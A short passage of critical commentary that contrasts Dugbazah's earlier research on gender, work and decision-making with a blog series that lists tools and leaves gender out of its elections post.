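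Dugbazah's earlier work suggests a different approach. Her thesis examined who does the work and who makes the decisions, while these two posts mostly list tools and assume that access to them brings influence. They are more like her 2012 talk in Geneva, which counted the machines and awards that women's groups had received. The series also keeps gender largely in separate posts. The elections post, published less than six weeks after the one on women in politics, names young people, minorities and people on low incomes as groups that vote less, but not women. Gender mainstreaming would have meant asking, for instance, whether a woman who shares her husband's phone could use the mobile registration that the post recommends.
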